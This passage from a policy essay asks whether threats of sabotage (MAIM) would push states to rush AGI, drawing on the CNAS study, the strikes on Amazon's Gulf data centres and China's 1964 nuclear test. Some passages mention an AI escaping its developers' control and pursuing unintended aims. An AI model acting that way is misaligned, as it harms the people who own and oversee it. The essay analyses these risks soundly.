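Of their replies, this one meets the sprint objection most directly, but a few months is very different from a few years. To have a 90 per cent chance of hitting a year-long recursion before it finishes, a rival needs an attack rate of about 19 per cent a month. For the same chance against a three-month recursion, it needs a rate of about 77 per cent a month, which means a better than even chance of attacking in any given month. If the recursion takes two weeks, the rival has to strike about six days after the start, on average, and in that time it must notice the recursion,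 decide what to do and carry out the attack. A threatened state that can shorten its recursion from a year to three months therefore makes its rival's task much harder, and Hendrycks and Khoja's range includes both durations.

They have a second answer in case a recursion turns out to be too fast. With good inspections, governments could agree on earlier red lines, limits that a project must not cross if its owner wants to avoid sabotage. Earlier limits would make it harder for a project to finish before an attack, but they would also put more projects under threat and require governments to accept inspectors before the most alarming work began.

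### Unclear limits and protected projects

A state can also exploit uncertainty about where the limit lies. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They find four of these missing from MAIM, including a clear red line, and the other three doubtful. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI advances in small steps, none of which may seem to justify a war. A state could take many of these steps openly and hurry only through the last few, while its rival was still deciding whether to act.

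Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a clear enough limit, and that a threat can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. The comparison helps show that vague threats can deter. But a foreign government loses little by leaving the American power grid alone, whereas MAIM would require a state to give up something it may consider vital to its survival. Such a state has much more reason to test the limit, or to hope it can finish its project before its rival decides it has passed the limit.

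Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments can keep talking, and that an early, mild act of sabotage can show a state that its project has gone too far. This could prevent a sprint that starts from a misunderstanding. But a state that already knows the limit and means to cross it might take the mild attack as a sign that it has little time left.

One of MAIM's defenders comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article that stealing the leader's model is arguably a form of sabotage. Other states are threatened by the gap between their AI and the leader's, and theft narrows that gap. Theft does not stop the sprinting state from finishing, but it could take away most of what it hoped to gain by finishing first. If the rival can run the stolen system too, the first state may have no veto at all.

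Wildeford and Delaney also suggest that instead of accepting MAIM, the United States could harden its AI projects, make their progress difficult for others to judge, and promise massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. The threat of retaliation might well deter China. They note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so even a Chinese cyberattack on a data centre could carry a risk of nuclear war.

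Hendrycks and Khoja object that hardening would take a lot of time and effort, make a state much less competitive, and could look to rivals like a drastic escalation. This is a serious objection to Wildeford and Delaney's proposal, but it may strengthen the sprint objection rather than answer it. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, a state that refuses to stop has one less alternative to speeding up. An agreement not to harden would have the same effect on any state that later decided to break out of the standoff.

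Others at RAND would rather make attacks less useful than threaten more of them. Besides hardening, Mazarr wants the United States and China to commit formally not to attack each other's AI development, and to keep investing so that neither falls far behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose "AGI Rideout", a strategy in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is explicitly not a plan for winning the race. If these plans worked, a state would have less need to finish before an attack and could survive coming second. Ordinary competition would continue, though, and Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone.

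### Judging how close a rival is

A state can outrun a threat of sabotage only if its rival notices its progress too late. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives several reasons this could happen. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but better algorithms are harder to observe and can matter just as much. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, after developing it with much less infrastructure than American companies used. Progress may also come in bursts that are over before intelligence agencies understand them. A rival watching the United States would have to track at least a dozen laboratories that work on leading models, some of them at several sites. Spying that reveals a rival's progress could also be used to copy its work, so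 each side has reason to resist being spied on.

As in Debs and Monteiro's model, poor information can encourage a state to pursue a project in secret and can also endanger a state that holds back. A rival might miss a new method, or mistake a national cloud computing programme for a bid for superintelligence. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack first. The same fear could equally persuade a government to try to finish its project before it is attacked.

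Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information and sudden advances make conflict more likely, but say that these problems come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They add that MAIM's inspections and agreed escalation steps would reduce the danger. They are probably right that governments would consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed it as a doctrine. But even if the race causes the instability, an explicit threat could still make a sprint more or less likely, and a government choosing a policy would need to know which.

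Inspections would make a secret sprint much harder, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect fear of sabotage to push governments towards accepting them. But a report on where a project runs and how far it has got would also help a rival attack it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, suggests that AI systems might one day inspect a site and report only whether it was following the rules. This would reduce the risk if both sides trusted the inspecting system.

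A series of RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI provides a little evidence of how officials might behave in such a crisis (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants based their recommendations for the American government on how much time they thought it had. Those who believed that AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This fits the fear that governments will act hastily if they believe AGI brings sudden dominance. However, the participants were reacting to the development of AGI, so their choices do not show whether a state under threat of sabotage would stop or speed up.

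### The CNAS study and what its author said

The idea of attacking data centres reached a much wider public in late summer 2026. On 27 August, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official. The study assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China.

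The study does not recommend bombing China. Three of its nine recommendations are that the United States hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and set up diplomatic channels on AI, including with China. The study does discuss attacks as options. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Stokes writes that a state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes the study as calling military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

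At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said more specifically that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures, which could include strikes on the data centres that train and run Chinese AGI. The Taiwanese outlet i-Media, in *US think tank lists bombing China's AI data centres as an option* (2026), reports that Stokes also admitted that such action could draw the two countries into all-out war. This proposal goes further than recommending an exercise, but it is still a call to prepare.

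Some of the press made Stokes's proposal sound like a call to attack. Wilkins joked that the idea was to bomb the data centres "to smithereens", and the Chinese news site Guancha headlined its article *"Utterly reckless": US think tank proposes attacking Chinese data centres* (2026). The difference between the actual recommendations and a call to attack matters to a government trying to guess how likely an attack is. But the headlines reached many more people than the recommendations did, and both may contribute to a government's fears.

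The study gives China less reason to sprint than the coverage suggests. It argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. It also considers sabotage of a leader that already has AGI, which implies that finishing first might not end the danger. CNAS also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not yet guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual. If both are right, China, the country the study discusses attacking, was not then racing to build AGI.

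### Reactions in China

The sharpest published reply came from Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, who wrote on 4 September that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. In *If the US strikes Chinese data centres, China should hit back at its homeland* (2026), Hu proposes attacks on American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and on targets in the United States itself. To reach the United States, China could fit conventional warheads to intercontinental missiles, which Hu says it could easily afford. Hu thinks Washington might risk a strike if it believed China would not respond in kind, and wants to remove that belief.

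Hu urged speed in building nuclear weapons rather than AI, writing that China should have more than 1,000 usable warheads as soon as possible, preferably before 2030. The Pentagon expects China to pass that number by then. Hu's proposal resembles the promise of retaliation that Wildeford and Delaney describe for the United States. If Washington believed China would retaliate, China would have less need to sprint on AI.

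Five days later, in *The US is truly desperate* (2026), Hu repeated the threat and asked Chinese think tanks to issue similar warnings. Hu was also angry that the deputy director of the CIA had since announced that American intelligence would treat private Chinese technology companies as legitimate targets, which is the lowest step on MAIM's escalation ladder. Hu advised China's leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States for the time being. This was the closest Hu came to recommending protection for the AI project, and it applied to researchers rather than buildings. Hu did mention that China was putting large data centres in thinly populated parts of the north and north-west, in line with the MAIM proposal, but gave no sign that the purpose was to protect the data centres or the cities.

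Other critics questioned the study's reasoning. In *AI expert: talk of attacking Chinese data centres shows US impatience* (2026), Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai AI research institute told Kankan News that AGI, much like the internet, is a foundation for almost all future technology, and that treating it as a nuclear weapon is a mistake. *"Utterly reckless": US think tank proposes military strikes on Chinese data centres* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese-language site Chinesepress, objected to turning technology into a military matter. It quoted William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who said it would be extremely reckless to strike data centres over what they might or might not do in future.

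None of these commentators argued that China should respond to the threat by developing AI faster or by burying or dispersing its data centres, but this is weak evidence about what the Chinese government would do. Hu wrote as a private citizen and observed that officials do not discuss such confrontations in public. According to a Reuters report cited by i-Media, the two governments were also preparing at the time for formal talks on AI safety in mid-September. The talks gave Beijing a reason to keep its response quiet, and it would have had an even better reason if it had decided to sprint.

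## What would make an AI project safe from attack

Hurrying to finish before an attack makes sense only if the finished system would make the state safer. Protection might come from copies of the model stored in many places, dispersed or buried computing, AI-strengthened cyber defence, new weapons, or the nuclear weapons a state already has. Some of these could be ready within days of finishing the model, while others would take years to build. Several do not depend on finishing the model, which weakens the case for hurrying, because a state can work on them while developing AI at a careful pace.

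### Copies of the model

Training an AI model produces a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A state could put copies in military bases, embassies and bank vaults within a day or two. If a rival has an 80 per cent chance of finding and destroying any given copy, independently of the others, it has about an 11 per cent chance of destroying all the copies if there are ten, and about a 1 per cent chance if there are twenty. A spy with a list of the hiding places would raise both figures a lot.

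Extra copies also give thieves more opportunities. If they have a 2 per cent chance of stealing any one copy, they have about a 33 per cent chance of getting at least one of twenty. The state can encrypt the copies and keep the keys elsewhere, but then the keys have to survive the attack too.

Copying protects an unfinished model less than a finished one. Developers regularly save snapshots during training, so bombing the data centre need not destroy the work already done, but the state still needs chips to finish the rest. Suppose a six-month training run loses its data centre after four months, and the best remaining site has a quarter of the capacity. The last two months of work would then take eight. At an attack rate of 5 per cent a month, the chance of finishing without another attack would fall from 90 per cent at the original speed to 67 per cent. A partly trained model is also unlikely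 to deter a rival.

A finished model still needs chips to run. A state could hide enough chips to run a few copies, but a large research programme needs large data centres. If a state planned to run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher and an attack left it with 5 per cent of its chips, it could run only about 500. Backup copies of the model stop a rival from destroying the capability for good, but the rival can still take away most of its usefulness until the state replaces the chips.

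### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran's strikes on Amazon's cloud business in the Gulf provide some evidence of how well copies and data centres survive attack. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Another drone landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it, Fortune (2026) reported. Amazon expected a slow recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes the strikes as possibly the first wartime attack aimed at data centres, and lists banking, payments and food delivery among the disrupted services.

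In mid-September Amazon announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, and was still working on two others there (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). Later attacks may have contributed to the losses in Bahrain. Amazon's service there was disrupted again after drone attacks in late March (Arab News, *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026), and in July Iran said it had hit the company's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

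Most customers in the Emirates were able to resume work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. In Bahrain, Amazon could not recover data that customers had not moved in time. Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that a fault in one zone does not stop the others. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes that this protection is limited when an attack physically damages several sites in a region. A state that wanted its model to survive would need to store copies much further apart.

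These strikes show that drones can put a data centre out of action for more than six months. They are weaker evidence about attacks on AI projects, because Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun and it hit commercial cloud sites just across the Gulf. Attacking a training centre deep inside the United States or China would be much harder and far more dangerous.

The threat of attack may also discourage investors. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) describes a planned complex in Abu Dhabi that would use 5 gigawatts of power, more than twice the output of the Hoover Dam. OpenAI was to be its first tenant but still had not signed a lease in mid-September. The strikes may not be the reason, but a rival could plausibly slow a project by frightening the companies that would pay for it.

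### Dispersed and buried computing

The largest AI sites are hard to duplicate quickly. According to the Hamiltonian Journal, a single campus can need around a gigawatt of power, and in some important areas new sites wait up to seven years for a grid connection. A state could shorten the wait by building its own power stations, but an attacker could hit those too.

Burying a data centre would protect its chips better than the equipment that keeps them running. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so a gigawatt site underground would still need a great deal of cooling equipment at the surface, as well as power lines. An attacker could destroy these without reaching the chips. Repairing them might take less time than replacing the chips, so burial would still help. But it could not guarantee safety, since the United States bombed even Fordow, Iran's uranium enrichment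 plant inside a mountain.

A finished model is easier to spread across many sites than a training run. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so long distances between them slow the work down. Copies of a finished model can each run on a separate group of chips and rarely need to communicate. A state with many commercial data centres could therefore move its model into them within weeks, whereas building enough sites to protect a large training run might take years. This is a benefit of finishing, but mainly for a state that already has plenty of spare computing power.

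### Stronger cyber defence

An AI system that repairs its owner's software needs no new factories, so it could arrive sooner than missile defences. Engineers would still have to install the repairs without breaking anything, and the system would not protect the project from a disloyal employee with the right passwords. A rival with similar AI could also search the project's software for flaws.

A state can improve its defences before it has superintelligence. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for protecting AI models from hostile states, using strictly separated compartments and devices that let data travel in only one direction. RAND concludes that companies could build these sites with proven technology. The sites are for inference, which means running a finished model. A training project is probably harder to protect, because many more people work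 on it and constantly change its software.

Good cyber defence may also change the kind of attack a state faces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects can resist cyberattack, missile strikes may be the only threat left. Suppose the 5 per cent monthly attack rate in the worked model consists of 4 per cent for cyberattack and 1 per cent for missiles. If the state blocks every cyberattack and its rival does not change its plans, the rate falls to 1 per cent. The state then takes 21 months to finish instead of 13, and accepts a 3 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 12. If its rival turns to missiles and the rate settles at 3 per cent, the state takes about 15 months and accepts a risk of 8 per cent. It is still less likely to be attacked than before, but an attack would now kill people and might start a war.

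### New weapons and nuclear retaliation

A finished AI system might design weapons that could disarm the attacker, but disarming a nuclear power would be extremely difficult. Patell and Guest note that a decisive advantage would require reducing the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level. If losing a single large city is unacceptable, destroying 95 per cent of the other side's warheads is not enough.

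In the Perry World House volume, James Fearon argues that even a state with superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work, and the attacker could not realistically test the whole operation beforehand. If a plan had 1,000 essential steps, each with a 99.99 per cent chance of success, it would still fail about one time in ten. The rival could make the task even harder by adding decoys. A cyberattack would probably disable the rival's communications only for a while, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

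Fearon thinks a near-perfect missile defence would be no easier to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm the defender's tracking. If defences did stop missiles, a nuclear state could instead use underwater drones or smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of concern about American missile defences.

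Fearon concedes that a technique for controlling people's minds would undo the argument, and that AI could improve the chances of a first strike against forces that do not change. The second concession matters if AI advances quickly, because the threatened state may need years to build new submarines, though the attacker would also need time to build its new weapons. Fearon's strongest point is probably that the plan would be hard to test, so political leaders would have to risk their own cities on an operation nobody had tried. The point is strong because it does not depend on how capable the AI is.

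If Fearon is right, a sprint could not free a state from the fear of nuclear retaliation, and its nuclear-armed rival would have less reason to attack. But the rival might still attack if it wrongly believed that its nuclear forces were about to become useless.

New weapons might instead protect the project by making retaliation more damaging. A cyber weapon that could shut down the attacker's economy would need no factories, and AI might produce it quickly. But demonstrating it could reveal the flaws it exploits, letting the other side fix them. A nuclear power can already threaten enormous destruction, so the new weapon would mainly help it deter smaller attacks, for which a threat of nuclear retaliation would not be believable.

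Existing US and Chinese nuclear weapons are much less useful against covert sabotage than against a large, open attack. Mueller observes that a state may not know who carried out a cyberattack or an assassination against it. A rival might also expect to get away with a limited open attack. Katzke and Futerman (2024) suggest in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state afraid of a decisive disadvantage might risk escalation if it thought it could keep the war limited.

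Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can prevail even if its conventional forces are weaker. In a dispute over AI, the attacker may care more, because it may fear for its survival while the project's owner is defending several data centres that it could eventually replace. The owner's nuclear threat is more convincing if the attack would also kill many people or threaten the owner's government. A nuclear state with good cyber defences and copies of its work might be fairly safe before it finished its project, but it could not be sure that a frightened rival would not attack.

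### Immunity through an intelligence recursion

An intelligence recursion might provide several of these protections quickly. Software defences could be ready during the recursion or soon after it, but most new weapons would still need factories and testing. Meanwhile, the project would need as much computing power as it could get, so it would depend heavily on its largest data centres when its rivals were most alarmed.

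Katzke and Futerman examine the case for racing to superintelligence on its own assumptions. They argue that a project could give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it progressed too fast for other states to develop similar systems or attack it first. But they say the risk of losing control is also, in theory, highest when progress is very fast. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its owner too if it escaped control. They do not estimate how likely such an escape is.

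Speed leaves engineers less time to study each new system. *Against racing to AGI* points out that it is often hard to tell whether results from less capable systems will apply to more capable ones. In a recursion, the systems could change every few weeks. The paper also sets out the counterargument that more capable AI gives safety researchers better systems to study and may do some of their research. If AI speeds up safety work as much as everything else, a fast recursion need not be more dangerous than slow progress.

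In the worked model, the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on the speed of safety work. Suppose a recursion takes three months and earlier safety work does not apply to the systems it produces. If τ stays at 6 months, the risk is about 61 per cent. The finished project then has negative expected value if a catastrophe is as bad as success is good. If AI researchers make safety work three times as fast, τ falls to 2 months and the risk to about 22 per cent. That is still high, but a government that expected to be attacked might accept it. However, a state in a hurry would be tempted to use its AI researchers on capabilities instead.

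Katzke and Futerman's argument applies most strongly to a state that wants to dominate its rivals. A state that only wants to protect its project can aim for a lower level of capability, and perhaps avoid a recursion altogether, because backups and better cyber defence do not require the power to defeat another country's military. Its rivals may doubt that it will stop at that level.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed governments would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if they expected others to. Root (2026) similarly suggests in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that the growing risks of misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) could create conditions for cooperation. These conclusions are of little help if one government doubts the danger or thinks its rival does.

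### Who would attack whom

So far the attack rate has been an assumption. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for RAND, examine what would make an attack more or less likely. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework:

- the expected shift in the balance of power, including its size and speed
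- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
- how much those actions would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including heavy demands from a stronger rival

The risk of attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also think the change will be fast and the first state will keep its lead. Slow adoption of AI by industry and the armed forces would make an attack less likely, because a state that is behind would have time to catch up. The later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also analyses three scenarios for preventive military action. Both versions find that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

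A plausible reason is that a state with AGI may have better weapons and cyber tools than its target, and so expect to lose less by attacking. A state without AGI would have to attack an opponent that is stronger or might soon be. The finding is a judgement about something that has never happened, and other researchers disagree about the overall danger. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of estimates of how likely preventive conflict is, and the proposers of MAIM at the high end.

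The finding weakens the leading state's case for rushing to build AGI. That state has relatively little to fear from rivals while it is still working on AGI, and it can use the time to make its system safe. Once it finishes, it may become the attacker. The state in second place may be fairly safe while neither country has AGI, but in greater danger after the leader has finished and before it has caught up.

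Suppose the second state is a year behind, and the leader attacks at a rate of 10 per cent a month once it has AGI. The second state has about a 30 per cent chance of catching up before an attack. Halving the gap to six months raises the chance to 55 per cent, so the second state has a strong reason to hurry. But at an attack rate of 1 per cent a month, halving the gap raises the chance only from 89 to 94 per cent. If Burdette and Demelash are right that war is unlikely, a second state that hurried would be taking a large safety risk to avoid an attack that probably wasn't coming.

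The second state could also steal the leader's model, which could save it many months of research and would remove the monopoly that the leader might attack to protect. Once the copy was running, the leader would gain less from an attack, though it might still want to destroy the second state's data centres. If Fearon is right, the leader could not safely conquer a second state with secure nuclear forces, so that state could decide that it did not need to catch up quickly. A second state without nuclear weapons would have more reason to fear the leader and to hurry.

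All this assumes that governments know who has AGI. CNAS distinguishes four periods: when both countries are pursuing AGI, when one is about to get it, when only one has it, and when both do. It warns that these may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. A leader might then attack without knowing that its rival had already caught up, or the rival might sprint because it wrongly believed that the leader had finished.

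### Resilience instead of speed

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a plan inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A familiar example is the missile submarine, which could survive a surprise attack and still retaliate. A government with secure submarines had less reason to launch its missiles early in a crisis, because it was less afraid of losing them if it waited. A government whose AI industry could survive an attack might likewise have less reason to rush AI development.

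Resilience can also help without being complete by a particular date. Every distant backup and spare power supply reduces the damage from an attack, whereas a rush to finish the project that ends a month too late may bring no protection. Clark quotes a similar recommendation from Burdette and Demelash's study, which favours dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centres if AGI depends on very large amounts of computing. Such measures would affect two variables in the study's framework by making an attack more expensive and less effective.

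The strategy suits a rich country that starts early. A state that expects an attack within months cannot wait seven years in a queue for electricity, though it can still store backups abroad and improve its cyber defences. Resilience also has a downside for everyone else. If both leading countries make their AI projects very hard to stop, neither can easily halt a reckless project in the other, even one close to losing control of its system.

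## China, 1963 to 1969: testing early under threat of attack

In September 1964 China's leaders had a finished atomic bomb. They could test it within weeks, hold it until spring, or wait until they had built a second set of nuclear bases. They tested it on 16 October. Officials in the United States, a much stronger country, had by then spent almost two years studying ways to attack the programme, so China seems to have chosen to test early rather than first make its programme harder to attack. The documents support part of this account, but they also show that the engineers were following a timetable set before the American studies began.

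### Washington considers an attack

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the American debate from declassified papers. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, told the CIA director that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act against it. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, listed ways to coerce China, including propaganda, sabotage, a blockade, air strikes on nuclear sites and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. They advised against the United States using open force on its own, because China might retaliate and the war might spread. They thought China might give in quickly if the Soviet Union cooperated.

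Kennedy therefore sounded out Moscow. Participants at a White House meeting on 21 June discussed an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities, according to a diary entry in the National Security Archive's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014). In July Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests. He also had instructions to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme himself or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and said having the bomb would make China "more restrained".

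The administration kept looking for other ways to stop China's nuclear program. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed commando raids on the nuclear sites. Kennedy doubted that aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, a nuclear site deep inland, without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing. It required many sorties, which is probably why they also suggested studying a nuclear attack.

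Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, made the most thorough case against these proposals. In 1963 he argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, and that China wanted it mainly to deter attacks on its territory. In April 1964 he added that bombing would delay the Chinese programme by perhaps four or five years, that the United States might not know where all the targets were, and that China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences.

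On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's chief advisers decided they would rather let China test than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". The president agreed the same day. They kept open the possibility of an attack if the United States and China were already fighting, or if the Soviet Union would join in. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, made clear to Bundy that Moscow took a Chinese bomb for granted. Johnson was also campaigning on a promise of peace, which must have made him more reluctant to attack.

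An American attack might also have hit the wrong place. China's first bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, but intelligence analysts assumed it would use plutonium and believed there was a plutonium reactor at Baotou. The Lanzhou plant had been producing weapons-grade uranium since January 1964, though Robert Johnson thought it "incomplete and possibly incompleteable". Zhan (2025), in *The United States used its air and space superiority*, blames such errors on preconceptions that clearer photographs did not correct. Johnson thought a sabotage team from Taiwan could conceivably destroy Baotou, but this would have left Lanzhou running. As late as 26 August the CIA expected no test before the end of the year.

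### What Chinese leaders knew

Although the American studies were secret, American hostility was public. On 1 August 1963 Kennedy told reporters that a nuclear China would create a "menacing situation", and that he would like to take steps to make it less likely. That autumn the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the president and his inner circle had agreed in principle to stop China "by whatever means", and that this would take only a few small explosions. Alsop overstated how settled the policy was, but readers in Beijing could not have known that.

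By August 1964, Chinese intelligence reports suggested that the Americans, or even the Soviets, might be considering action against the nuclear facilities, according to The Star's *How China used a 'paper tiger' to emerge as a nuclear weapon superpower* (2024). A newspaper's summary, written sixty years later, is weak evidence of how seriously the leaders took these reports. Their actions that month are better evidence. On 19 August, soon after the United States bombed North Vietnam, three senior officials, Li, Bo and Luo, sent Mao Zedong, the Communist Party chairman, proposals for protecting the economy from surprise attack. *Report on How Our Country's Economic Construction Should Prepare Itself* (1964) proposes starting no new projects in the fifteen largest cities and moving existing factories inland, or splitting them in two and moving one half. New plants everywhere were to be dispersed,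 hidden and close to mountains.

Engineers finished assembling the bomb on the same day. But the report covers railways, reservoirs, universities and arms factories, and does not single out the nuclear plants. It shows that China's leaders feared a large war, which is different from expecting a raid on a few nuclear sites. Li Danhui (2000), in *Mao Zedong's Security Strategy and Its Change, 1964–65*, likewise describes 1964 as the year Mao decided to change China's whole defence strategy.

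### The choice of September 1964

A special commission under the premier, Zhou Enlai, met on 16 and 17 September to discuss the date of the test. Some members wanted October and others the following spring, according to ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an extract from a book by the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel. On 21 September Zhou put three options to Mao in *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion* (1964):

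- test between mid-October and early November, after at least twenty days of preparation
- test in April or May 1965, together with a bomb dropped from an aircraft
- delay on strategic grounds, so that the test would fit in with the building of a second set of bases and the production of missiles and warheads

In his letter, Zhou did not explain the strategic grounds for waiting. A plausible reading is that a test would remove any doubt about the programme and might provoke an attack while China still had only one set of plants. If China waited, it could hide its progress while it hardened the programme by building spare plants, then reveal the bomb, the missiles to carry it and the spare plants at about the same time.

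But that could have taken a long time. China later built nuclear plants in the interior, and some took many years. Work on an underground plutonium plant near Chongqing began in 1967, and the plant was still unfinished when the government cancelled it in 1984. During a long wait, an enemy might have attacked anyway, not knowing that China had a bomb that might have deterred it.

Mao chose to test soon. ThePrint's extract quotes his reason as "since it will scare people, let's do it earlier". This is the most direct evidence of his motive, but it is ambiguous. He may have wanted to deter an attack on the nuclear sites, or to scare China's enemies in general. Burr and Richelson note that Mao had believed since the 1950s that even a few weapons would raise China's prestige. If he wanted prestige and a general deterrent, he had good reason to test early even if nobody had threatened the sites.

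Mao may have hurried to forestall an American attack, but most of the danger had already passed. President Johnson's advisers rejected an unprovoked strike within about a day of the start of the commission's meeting in Beijing, though neither side knew of the other's discussion.

The United States had also never told China clearly that it would attack unless the programme stopped. On 4 September William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior State Department official, suggested that a speech by the secretary of state might hint at preventive action. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China defend itself and give it a justification for building the bomb. China's leaders therefore had to guess at the danger from scattered signs. Nobody had offered them safety in return for stopping, so the case cannot show whether a clear threat with a credible assurance would have persuaded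 them to stop.

### Precautions before the test

Five days before the explosion, the leaders prepared for a possible attack. In *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al.* (1964), Zhou asks Luo Ruiqing, the chief of the general staff, to have his staff check and direct air defence. He makes Liu Jie, the minister in charge of the nuclear industry, responsible for secrecy and for moving data, equipment and instruments. The published English translation obscures the order to move them, but the Chinese text is clear. The letter is the best evidence that fear of attack affected the leaders' actions around the time of the test.

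The protection was limited, though. The American military estimated that China had about fifteen anti-aircraft missile sites in the whole country at the end of 1964, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1964 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000). China relied more on secrecy. Zhou allowed only eight people to know the date and gave them code words to use on the telephone. The bomb was "Miss Qiu", the test tower was her "dressing table" and the detonator was her "braid".

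China only partly succeeded in keeping the test date secret. Satellite photographs showed the tower at the test site, Lop Nur, and on 29 September the State Department told reporters that a test might come at any time. The Americans hoped that announcing the test first would reduce its political effect.

### What the engineers hurried

The fullest account of the work is the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), an American translation of an official Chinese history. In September 1962 the ministry in charge of the bomb set a goal of testing it within two years. The weapons institute then scheduled 21 months of preparations and a test in the winter of 1964. It sent the schedule to the country's leaders on 10 October 1962, three months before Bundy's conversation with the CIA director. The history describes the schedule as extremely tight, but the engineers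 kept to it, and the test took place a little before winter.

Much of the earlier haste came from losing Soviet help. Moscow began to withdraw its support in 1959. At that point the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was far more advanced than the plutonium reactor, which soon had little more than a concrete base. The ministry suspended work on the reactor and concentrated on uranium. China also lost its promised supply of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. Its scientists set up makeshift production lines, one in three months, while others built the permanent factory.

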